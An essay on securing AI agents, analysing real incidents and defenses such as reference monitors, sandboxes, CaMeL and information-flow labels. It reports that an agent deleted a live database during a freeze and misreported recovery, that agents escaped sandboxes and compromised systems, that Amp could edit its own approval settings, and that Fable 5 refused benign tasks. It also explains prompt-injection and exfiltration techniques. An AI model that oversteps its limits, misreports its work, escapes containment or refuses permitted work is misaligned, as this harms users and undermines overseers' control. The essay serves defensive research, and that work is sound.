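In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran commands that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin described this on X as it happened, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion there and apologized.

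The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back, so the lasting damage was slight. Someone who believed the agent might have lost the data permanently.

Lemkin also published the agent's explanations of its behavior, including a claim that it had panicked. These explanations are poor evidence of the cause, because a model generates an account of its earlier actions the same way it generates any other text. It may have no record of why it issued a particular command.

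Of these incidents, this one best fits the slogan that a prompt is only a request. Lemkin had stated the freeze only in the conversation, and the agent still had the technical power to delete the data. A perfectly obedient model would have left the database alone. But when no freeze is in effect, even an obedient agent with permission to make changes can run a destructive command by mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege mainly because of such accidents. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which limits the data a mistaken command can affect.

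### Would obedience have been enough?

The table compares the incidents. The answers for Meta and Binance depend on what the two companies have disclosed.

| Incident | Privilege held | Missing check | Known damage | Would an obedient model have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026 | Start a password reset for any account | Whether the email address belonged to the account | Up to 20,225 accounts taken over | No, if Meta's explanation is right |
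| Lenovo, 2025 | Show text in the browsers of logged-in staff | Disabling code in the chatbot's answers | None beyond the researchers' demonstration | Only with a rule against such code |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Read private mail and load outside images | Whether inbox data could go to that server | No named victims | Yes |
| ShareLeak, 2026 | Use authorized actions in Outlook | Whether the data could go to that recipient | No named victims | Yes |
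| Binance, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Helped hackers toward a $6.3 billion theft | Probably not |
| Replit, 2025 | Delete live data | Separation of live data from development | Records lost, then restored | Yes, during the freeze |

Obedience would probably not have helped in the two incidents with serious known losses. It would have prevented EchoLeak, ShareLeak and the deletion at Replit, but those did little or no known lasting harm. With so few cases, this pattern could easily be due to chance. Researchers found the Microsoft flaws before any known criminal did, and Lemkin was lucky that his data could be recovered.

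Better models may solve only part of the problem. Newer models resist hidden instructions much better than those of 2025, so an attack like EchoLeak should now be harder to carry out. But if Meta's explanation is right, that progress would not have protected Instagram's users, because even a model that always followed its operator's rules would have passed the attackers' requests to the same broken software.

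The incidents therefore support the argument's conclusion partly for a different reason than its advocates usually give. At Meta, software had to check the request because the assistant couldn't identify who was typing, however well it followed instructions.

A skeptic could say that this makes the language model irrelevant, and would be largely right. Comparing an address with the one on file, disabling code in text from outside, and keeping powerful credentials off laptops were all standard advice before chatbots existed, so a good part of the remedy is also old. But the model did matter in some cases. Ordinary email software displays a message without carrying out the requests in it, and a conventional database program doesn't delete records on its own during a freeze. Even at Lenovo, the company's software ran the code because it came from the company's own chatbot, and a customer could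 make the chatbot write it.

Human support staff give accounts to impostors too, but Paganini points out that an AI system can repeat the mistake thousands of times. Meta's count is consistent with that. However, software without a model also repeats its mistakes, and the bug Meta described was in such software.

### Why the incidents give no rate

Six incidents cannot show how often agents with real powers cause harm, because each became public for reasons that have little to do with how common such failures are. Meta had to notify state officials about the accounts, and Lemkin has a large audience. The Microsoft and Lenovo flaws are known because security companies and researchers look for weaknesses in famous products and publish the ones they find, but they rarely write about tests that find nothing.

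Companies can also keep many failures to themselves. A retailer whose agent pays a few refunds to the wrong people may record them as ordinary fraud, and an employee whose agent deletes a file may restore it and tell nobody. Public incidents would then undercount the failures. But journalists have a reason to put "AI" in the headline even when the model played a small part, as it did at Binance, and this exaggerates the technology's role.

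Fisher cites a warning by the security company Zenity that 3,500 public-facing agents were open to attacks similar to the one on Lenovo. Without knowing how many agents Zenity examined and what the vulnerable ones could do, we can't tell whether that number is alarming or reassuring. Fisher also mentions researchers who extracted entire customer records from a replica of a McKinsey support bot. Such a test can show that a design is weak, but no McKinsey customers lost anything in it.

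Meta's letter does not give the number of recovery requests the assistant handled or the number that came from impostors, both of which are needed to calculate a rate. It also omits the number of accounts impostors had obtained through the older routes, which one would also need to judge whether the assistant was worse than the support it replaced.

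## What should stand between a model and a sensitive system?

Meta's recovery software failed to compare two email addresses, a check that doesn't require understanding the conversation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes building agents around checks of this kind. The paper treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and software outside the model decides which actions take effect. That software refuses a harmful request whether an attacker fooled the model or the model made a mistake or picked up bad goals in training.

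Training a model to resist attacks still helps, because fewer harmful requests reach the software. In the paper's view, though, the security argument should hold for any model. If it does, the retailer can switch to a cheaper model without reassessing what an impostor could reach.

In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this idea in many recent designs, under names such as virtualization, privilege separation and typed interfaces. In their view, these designs all use the system's structure, rather than prompts, to enforce its boundaries.

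### A small trusted core

Some parts of the system still have to work correctly, and security engineers call these the trusted computing base. For an agent, they include the operating system, the barriers that confine the agent, the policy, and the reference monitor that applies it. They don't include the model or most tools.

A US government security control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires a reference monitor to be tamperproof, to run on every request, and to be small enough to analyze and test completely. Adopting the control is optional, and none of the standard baselines includes it, not even the one for high-impact systems.

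*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a monitor for agents designed to meet these conditions. Every tool call the model makes must pass through ARM, which runs as a separate process with rules the agent cannot change. ARM applies four layers of fixed checks in order and blocks the call if it fails any layer.

Small size matters because ordinary use does not reveal security flaws. Customers who change their own addresses never find out whether the software would also let them change a stranger's. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that engineers have to look for such flaws by reading the code line by line, which is practical only if the code is short. They also advised refusing anything the rules do not explicitly permit. Customers will complain if the retailer forgets to permit something, but the retailer may not learn for weeks that it forgot to forbid something.

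### Layers of protection

The first design choice is which tools to give the agent. The retailer could provide a general tool that runs any database command, or a narrow one that changes one customer's email address. Requests to the narrow tool are easy to check because each one specifies the action and its target. A general command can do almost anything, and its effects may be hard to predict from its text.

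Coding agents are hard to monitor because they type commands into a terminal. *Tether* (2026) points out that existing monitors assume structured requests with known meanings, while terminal commands are ambiguous. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for human approval before running many commands that could send data out. But it mistakenly let a common network-testing command run without approval, and a researcher showed that this command could also send out secrets, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

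*Tether* deals with the ambiguity by using the operations a command requests from the operating system to infer whether the agent is reading, copying or uploading something. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's environment, because a monitor that checks only tool calls misses actions the agent doesn't declare.

The retailer can avoid the difficulty, since a support agent doesn't need a terminal. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) made a similar choice in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*. Their system, GAAP, stops personal assistants from disclosing private data without permission. They built it for assistants with well-defined tools and left out coding agents, whose improvised scripts are harder to analyze. In their tests, GAAP blocked every disclosure attack but lowered the rate of completed tasks by up to 10%.

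A narrow tool can still act on the wrong person's account, so the next layer is identity. When a customer logs in, the retailer's server opens a session, a record of who is using the site. The address tool should take the account from this session, with no field for an account number. The model then can't select another customer's account, even if an impostor's messages lead it to try. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. A conversation can't provide one because a user can type any customer's name.

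The system that receives the request has to make this check even if its owner runs no agent. The Coalition for Secure AI, citing an August 2026 report by ABC Australia, describes a consumer's agent that canceled a stranger's gym reservation without being asked to. The gym's booking system did not check whether the person canceling a reservation had made it.

The agent's tools also need credentials, such as the password to the order database, and the model should never have them. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise against keeping secrets in system prompts because those prompts can leak. The retailer can keep the password in the program that runs the tool. When the model calls the tool to look up an order, the program logs in to the database and returns only the order.

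Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Better resistance to strangers' instructions would not have helped, because the request came from Claude's own user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same, and concludes that the only reliable defenses were to put the credentials out of reach and to block the outgoing message. In Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The machine instead gets a token with narrower permissions for that session, and Anthropic can revoke the token without affecting the user's login.

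The database should also limit what each tool can do, because hiding the password from the model doesn't limit how the tool uses it. The program that looks up orders can log in with an account that can only read orders, so a flaw in the program can't change anything. Anthropic says companies can deploy an agent with read-only access far more widely than one that writes to live data.

The retailer can set a spending limit for powers that are hard to divide this way. Suppose the agent may refund up to $50 per order and $2,000 per day in total. An attacker with complete control of the model could take $2,000 a day, or $88,000 over the 44 days that Meta's breach lasted. The daily total has to cover all customers together, because one attacker can open many accounts. It should also include failed attempts. *Agenra* (2026) counts every permitted attempt against its quota, even if the tool reports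 an error, because the action may have gone through anyway.

An agent that writes and runs its own programs needs a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic uses a different kind for each product. Claude's chat website runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a container that lasts for one session. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files on the user's computer but write only inside the project folder. Cowork's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and can reach only the folders the user has chosen. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

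The last layer limits outgoing network traffic, because an agent that has read private data may otherwise send it anywhere. Claude Code's sandbox blocks the network by default. Cowork allows a list of approved destinations, which included Anthropic's servers because Cowork needs to contact them. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers, and the filter let the documents through because the destination was approved. Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the session's own token, and it has concluded that approving a destination means approving everything an agent can do there.

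### The retailer's agent in three versions

These layers change how much damage a completely fooled model can do. In the administrator version, the retailer connects its agent to the interface senior support staff use, which can search, edit and delete any customer's record. The only restrictions are in the system prompt.

In the **confirmation version**, the agent has one tool, which starts an address change for the logged-in account. The tool opens an ordinary web form, where the customer types the new address. The software then sends a message to the address on file with a code, the new address, and an explanation of what the code will do. The customer enters the code in the form, not in the chat.

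The customer supplies the new address because, if the model did, instructions hidden in a product review could get the model to enter an attacker's address and then ask the customer for the code "to verify your identity".

In the **handover version**, the agent can only pass the conversation to a member of staff. The table shows the worst a fully steered model could do in each case, leaving aside the order lookup tool.

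| Harm | Administrator | Confirmation | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over strangers' accounts | Yes, until someone stops it | No | Only by misleading staff |
| Take over the logged-in customer's account | Yes | Only by persuading the customer to enter an attacker's address and then the code | Only by misleading staff |
| Read or delete customer records | Yes, all of them | No | No |
| Waste people's time | Yes | Unwanted forms and codes, up to a set limit | A queue full of false cases |
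| Deceive the customer in the chat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the confirmation version, the agent lets a customer do little that they couldn't already do on the website's settings page. Someone who finds a browser logged in to both the shop and the owner's email could get past the code, but they could also do that without the agent. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a widely used guide for web developers, recommends asking for the account's current credentials before changing its email address, which would stop this person too.

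All three versions let the model write to the customer, so a steered model could send a link to a fake login page. The retailer can remove outside links and disable code in the agent's replies, but ordinary software can't check that every sentence is honest.

The handover version may not be the safest, though it looks the most cautious. The person who receives the case may have access to the administrator interface, and the attacker then has to persuade a human, perhaps with the help of a misleading summary by the model. The retailer can reduce this risk by forwarding the original conversation and requiring the same identity check in the software its staff use. The retailer needs some route to a person anyway, because a customer who has lost access to the old mailbox cannot receive the code.

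### Eleven attacks analyzed afterwards

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports its proposal with eleven attacks on real products and identifies the security principles each one violated. According to its summary, all eleven violated secure information flow, the principle that private data must not reach places where it doesn't belong. The table gives the other principles. Tamper resistance means nobody can alter the trusted core, and "human weak link" means a design should allow for people's mistakes.

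| Product or attack | What the attacker could get | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private data such as emails | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| ChatGPT's memory | The user's later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| ChatGPT Operator | Personal details from a site where the user was logged in | Human weak link |
| Claude Code | Secrets such as API keys | Least privilege |
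| Cursor | Secrets from code repositories, cloud credentials | Least privilege |
| Devin, exposed ports | All of the agent's files | Least privilege |
| Devin, secret leaks | Passwords and other stored secrets | Least privilege |
| Amp | Control of commands on a developer's computer | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | The user's account | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Unauthorized actions in the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
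| AI ClickFix | Control of commands on the agent's computer | Least privilege, human weak link |

Amp, a coding agent, could edit the settings that determined which commands it could run without approval. If its developer had prevented it from changing those settings, the attack that exploited this ability would have failed no matter how thoroughly the attacker had fooled the model.

But this analysis was done after the fact, and nobody rebuilt the eleven products according to the principles and attacked them again. The classification is also somewhat loose. The paper's description of the attack on ChatGPT's memory lists a violation of least privilege that its summary omits, and its description of the attack on Cursor lists violations of complete mediation and tamper resistance that the summary also omits. According to the paper, some of its remedies are incomplete. For Copilot, for example,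 nobody could list every safe web address.

The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from one researcher, J. Rehberger, whose blog, Embrace the Red, appears among the paper's affiliations. Attacks that a skilled specialist found in well-known products can't show how much of the harm from agents these principles would prevent.

### What a monitor costs in practice

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor called FORGE. It records messages, tool calls and results, and tracks which of them may have influenced others. Before each action, it checks this record against logical rules. One rule blocks an outgoing message if the message depends on both untrusted text and private data.

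One test of FORGE simulated an airline's customer service, with rules about bookings, cancellations and refunds. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted 50 tasks four times, with and without FORGE. Their prompts included the airline's written policy in both cases. When the monitor blocked an action, it gave the agent the reason, and the agent could try something else. With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 gained the most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. In a similar test of retail service, the average rose only slightly, from 86.3% to 87.4%.

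FORGE interfered with ordinary tasks much more in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles banking, travel, messages and office work while some of the text it reads contains hostile instructions. The researchers used GPT-4o, an old model, with a simple defense that repeats the user's request. Attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time without FORGE and less than 1% with it, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter policy, which blocked important actions once the agent had read untrusted text, completion fell to 33.2%. The few attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's written reply, which the monitor did not check.

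The two tests used different models and rules, so their results can't be compared cleanly. Still, they suggest that a monitor interferes little with an agent's work when the operator knows in advance what the agent should be allowed to do. An airline knows this for cancellations because it has written rules for them. It is harder to know for a general assistant, which has to do whatever its user asks.

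### Rules for open-ended work

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges this difficulty. A phone app's developer can list the permissions the app needs because it does a fixed set of things, but an agent's task may change mid-conversation, and the right permissions change with it. *Kairos* adds that whether an action is authorized often depends on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block an action must therefore either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

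*Kairos* holds uncertain actions in a staging area and decides later whether to release them. Similarly, the retailer could delay each address change for a day and notify the old address. This works only when a delay does little harm, so it wouldn't suit a customer who needs a parcel redirected the same afternoon.

Even a narrow job has rules that are hard to express as limits on a tool call. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives examples from customer service, such as requiring that the customer has explicitly confirmed a booking, or that the agent has offered insurance and received an answer. An operator can make some of these checkable by software, for instance by having the customer press a button to confirm. Other rules depend on the customer's word. FORGE's airline policy includes a rule about the reason a customer gives for canceling, which the customer can satisfy by lying.

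Models also sometimes break the rules when nothing else enforces them. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on business-software tasks, some of which came with forbidden actions or protected data. The agents broke at least one prohibition in 8.8% of 2,640 attempts at those tasks. The benchmark defined each prohibition as a check on an action, its details or the protected data, so a monitor with the same rules could have blocked many of the violations before they took effect.

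The objection about open-ended work is weak for the retailer, whose agent does a few known jobs. It is much stronger for a personal assistant with access to someone's whole digital life. A strict policy would make that assistant far less useful, and a loose one might permit the action an attacker wants.

### Correct enforcement of a wrong rule

A monitor enforces the policy it is given, which may not be the one its operator intended. Even a simple rule like "Only the owner may change the address" requires an engineer to decide whether "owner" includes a husband who shares the account or the executor of a customer who has died.

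Some rules are lost when a written policy is converted into software. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model to turn a company's written policy into checks on tool calls. It found candidate rules in only six of the eight sections of an airline's policy and eight of the twelve sections of a retailer's. If a clause was missing from both the generated rules and the researchers' reference rules, no check enforced it and the tests did not measure the omission. *Agenra* notes that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy.

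A correct rule can also be applied to false facts. In an example from *Agenra*, a monitor follows its lookup rule correctly but gets the wrong address from a compromised directory. In the confirmation version of the retailer's agent, an attacker who had already changed the address on file would receive the code, and every check would pass.

*Tether* and *Agenra* both use Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, to verify that their monitors' core decisions follow the policy. But such a proof can't show that the policy matches what a manager meant by a sentence in English. That would require showing that the sentence and the formal rules lead to the same decision in every situation the system could reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem, because the sentence may be ambiguous.

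This objection is sound, and Meta's missing check on email addresses shows how much damage one faulty rule can do. But a faulty rule is usually easier to find and fix than a faulty tendency in a model. If Meta's explanation is right, its engineers could have found the bug by requesting a single reset with an address that did not belong to the account. Once they fixed it, the check would have given the right answer every time.

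### Agents that get out

Capable agents may also find flaws in the barriers around them. In one case, with no outside attacker directing them, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs got past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the barriers in this case did not meet its principles. Some routes out were unchecked, and the agents had more access than their tasks required. The paper concludes that the incident shows the need for better containment, not that containment is futile.

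This reply is reasonable but limited, because almost any escape will turn out to have used a route nobody had checked. An operator that believes its barriers are complete can't tell from the principles alone whether it is right. The paper itself says that complete barriers are difficult to build and validate, especially when they depend on large, general-purpose services.

Its stronger point is that explicit rules are easier to improve than a model's behavior. Engineers can trace each refusal to the rule that caused it and check the rules against a specification. If the monitor works correctly, they can also tighten a rule without allowing anything the old rule blocked. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, as the setback with Mythos 5 showed.

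Experience so far suggests that agents use openings people have left more often than they break well-tested barriers. The Coalition for Secure AI reviewed several incidents and found that in most of them the agent had used network access that its operator had granted on purpose or left open by mistake, rather than escaping from a sandbox. The coalition also warns that sandboxes can have flaws, and Anthropic has seen Claude models escape from one to finish a task. In Anthropic's products, though, the established isolation software has been dependable, while the network filter the company built itself failed. These reports cover past models, and a more capable model may find flaws that earlier ones missed.

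The danger therefore depends on how much the agent can try. A coding agent with a terminal can run any program it writes against its sandbox, thousands of times if nobody stops it. The retailer's agent in the confirmation version can only write text and open a form for the logged-in customer. To do more, it would have to exploit a flaw in the form or in the software that displays its text or passes on its requests. The retailer's engineers can test those thoroughly.

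## Can an agent read untrusted text without obeying it?

The retailer's support agent is fairly easy to confine because it serves one logged-in customer at a time and needs only a few actions. An assistant for the retailer's own staff is harder to confine. Suppose Ana, who works in purchasing, has an assistant that reads her email, opens her files and sends messages for her. It has to read text from strangers, see private documents and write to people outside the company, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

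Tighter permissions don't solve this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected instruction can still make an agent misuse its permission to send email, which is the problem ShareLeak exposed. Ana's assistant may open the salary file and may email a supplier, but it should not send the file to the supplier. A sandbox controls whether an agent can get information, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that controlling what the agent then does with it takes a separate mechanism.

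### One model plans and another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them and carries out the actions.

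Suppose Ana asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1, and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name $VAR2, and the controller replaces that name with the summary when it shows the reply to Ana.

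An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't delete or forward anything, because only a model without tools reads the email. Willison allowed one exception. The controller can safely show the privileged model answers that software can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection fails if a single programming mistake lets a stranger's text reach the privileged model. A corrupted summary can still deceive Ana, for example into pasting private data into a website.

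The design also had a flaw that Willison had missed. Researchers at Google DeepMind described it in 2025, when they introduced a system called CaMeL. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model must have the quarantined model read the notes, so an attacker who can add text to them can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it has taken the steps the user asked for.

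### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a label to every piece of data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. If Ana made the request about Bob's document, the privileged model would see her words and a description of the tools, and would write a short program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, it might look like this:

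```
notes    = get_latest_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = get_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The function `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. The privileged model writes the whole program before the notes are opened, so the notes cannot affect which steps the program contains.

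An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and has the quarantined model extract the address, which must be in email format. It then has the model extract the document's name and fetches the file.

The interpreter also labels each value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the labels as a record of where a value came from and who may read it. The address and the document's name come from the notes, so they inherit the notes' label. The document's label lists the people with access to the file, here Ana and Bob.

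Before sending the email, the interpreter passes the proposed call and its labels to a policy, a short function that returns "allow" or "deny". A sensible email policy requires every recipient of a document to already have permission to read it. The interpreter then sends the email if the address is Bob's, but blocks it or asks Ana to decide if the address belongs to a stranger.

The table shows what an attacker can achieve under this policy if instructions hidden in the notes completely fool the quarantined model.

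| The attacker wants to | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a step, such as deleting Ana's files | Fails, because the program has no such step |
| Send the document to an outside address | The address changes, but the policy stops the email |
| Send Bob the salary file instead | The file changes, but the policy stops the email because Bob may not read it |
| Send Bob an outdated price list that he may read | Succeeds |
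| Prevent Bob from getting anything | Succeeds, for example by giving no address |

A program's control flow is the choice and order of its steps, and its data flow is the movement of values through them. Writing the program first protects the control flow. Protecting the data flow depends on the labels and on somebody having written good policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, found the need for good policies worrying because he struggles to think them through himself.

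CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so it may block the last step after the earlier ones have taken effect. The CaMeLoT system adds a check of the whole program before it starts. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team has a rule that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If a program has no approval step before the disconnection, CaMeLoT rejects it and returns the reason to the privileged model, so that the model can write a better one. Rules about actual values, such as whether an address is really Bob's, can still be checked only when the program runs.

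### Why labels spread

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control. Software that uses this technique labels data at its source, carries the labels along whenever a program combines data, and checks them before the data reaches a sensitive destination. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, connects the technique to computer security research from the 1970s.

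When a program combines two values *x* and *y*, it combines their labels by two rules:

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*x*, *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

Only people allowed to read both originals may read the result, and anyone who could have written either original might have influenced it. Suppose Ana, Bob and Carla can read a supplier's contract, and Bob, Carla and Dev can read a budget. Only Bob and Carla may read a report based on both. If a stranger wrote one paragraph of the contract, the report also counts as partly the stranger's work.

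In an ordinary program, software can often trace which inputs affected a result. A language model mixes everything it reads, so it is safest to assume that each word it writes depends on its entire input. Once a single-model assistant has read one email from a stranger, its next tool call counts as untrusted, and so does everything it writes after the result of that call returns to the conversation. If the policy bars untrusted text from triggering important actions, the assistant can do hardly anything for the rest of the conversation. Each private file it opens also shrinks the group of people it may write to.

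*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, measured this effect on AgentDojo, the assistant benchmark from the FORGE tests. It compared a basic agent, a single GPT-4o model that read everything, with the study's own agent, FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the planning model. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed when there were no attacks.

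| Tasks | Basic agent, no policy | Basic agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the basic agent without a policy, and none against either agent with one. The policy made the basic agent nearly useless for messaging. It did not make the agent less useful for travel, where it allowed many tools to run on untrusted text as long as no private data leaked.

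FIDES limits the spread by hiding a value behind a variable name whenever showing it would make the conversation less trusted. Unlike CaMeL, it chooses one step at a time, so the planning model can still use the results it sees to choose the next step. If that step depends on a hidden value, the planning model can query a quarantined model, which must answer in a restricted form. For example, if Ana wants any meeting requested by email to go into her calendar, the quarantined model can be limited to answering "yes" or "no" to whether an email contains a request. If the answer is "yes", the planning model creates the event using variables whose contents it never sees.

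A "yes" has no room for an instruction, so a policy may reasonably let it influence an action. A stranger could still put a bogus meeting in Ana's calendar by asking for one. (The tests left out these restricted answers, because most of the tasks didn't need them.)

FIDES fails some tasks by design. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy blocks the payment because the file is untrusted. Costa and colleagues classified about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as ones where the right actions depend on what the agent finds. A person who pays a bill is also following instructions in a document from outside. If the label only marks the document as untrusted, the software can't tell a bill that Ana wants paid from a forged one.

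### How much useful work is lost

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL with other defenses on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The researchers couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used the published ones, but they ran the undefended agent themselves. They also tested a much simpler defense of their own, the Sanitizer, in which a second model removes anything suspicious from each tool's output before the agent reads it. The figures are percentages.

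| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 50 | 58 |
| CaMeL | 54 | 55 | 0 |
| Sanitizer | 74 | 69 | 0 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed far fewer ordinary tasks. It also needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as ordinary tool calling, which makes each task more expensive.

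*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a larger loss. In its test, CaMeL again stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 but did not stop every attack. It lets the agent choose its next step after each result, as most agents do. The test ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

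GPT-4o is an old model, and CaMeL depends heavily on how well a model can write a program for data it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models. It split AgentDojo's tools among teams of specialized agents, such as one for email and one for the calendar, and an orchestrator assigned their work. The table gives percentages for teams without CaMeL and teams in which every agent used it.

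| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91 | 84 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87 | 73 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78 | 38 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76 | 42 | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28 | 13 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

The completion rates for Fable 5 cover only 45 of the 97 tasks, because it refused the other 52 even when they contained no attack. The researchers suspect the model associated the benchmark with hostile use.

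Stronger models lost much less here, but the pattern isn't consistent. On a second benchmark, about maintaining industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 lost only about five percentage points with CaMeL (from 87.5% to 82.1%), while Fable 5 lost about 21 (from 88.4% to 67.0%). All these agents ran without data-flow policies. Real policies would also block some legitimate actions, so the full loss is probably larger.

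Most of the failures happened because the agent committed to a program too early. Sometimes the need for an extra step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In other cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the orchestrator's program continued without detecting the substitution.

CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by 13 points and prevented no attacks, because none succeeded without it. This table alone is not a good reason to leave CaMeL out, because AgentDojo is an easy test. Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded from the Sanitizer's perfect score that the benchmark's attacks are too weak, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's zero as evidence of general resistance. Claude Sonnet 5 also looked nearly immune until Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker. CaMeL's design prevents any attacker,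 however well trained, from adding a step to its program as long as the interpreter works correctly, so a benchmark score of zero adds little assurance.

Designs that give up this assurance can interfere much less with the agent's work. In AgentVisor, a second model reviews each tool call and sees the user's request and a summary of earlier steps, but not the untrusted text. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time and that the agent completed only 1.45% less of its work on average. But the reviewer is also a language model, and the attacks were hand-written and did not adapt to it. When the reviewer objects, the agent can correct the call once, and the software runs the corrected version without another review.

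### Where one agent hands over to another

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work in teams. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the team to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The agent that read the database and the orchestrator both followed their programs. But the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which handled messages, and that agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. It wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

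The label disappeared when one agent's data became another agent's instructions. The researchers call this boundary laundering, and it accounts for every successful attack on CaMeL in their table. They also prove that it is possible in almost any team of this kind with a tool that returns untrusted text.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and other values with their labels. The instruction must not depend on anything a tool has returned, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the other values. This stopped all the remaining attacks. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73% to 66%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 38% to 25%, while Fable 5's stayed at 84% on the tasks it didn't refuse.

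The interpreter can also make mistakes. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby and others which found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influences. For example, if a program sets a value only when the notes mention a certain word, the value depends on the notes without being copied from them, and the interpreter may still treat it as trusted. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. Programmers can fix it, but until they do, the system provides less protection than it was designed to.

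### False data and correct plans

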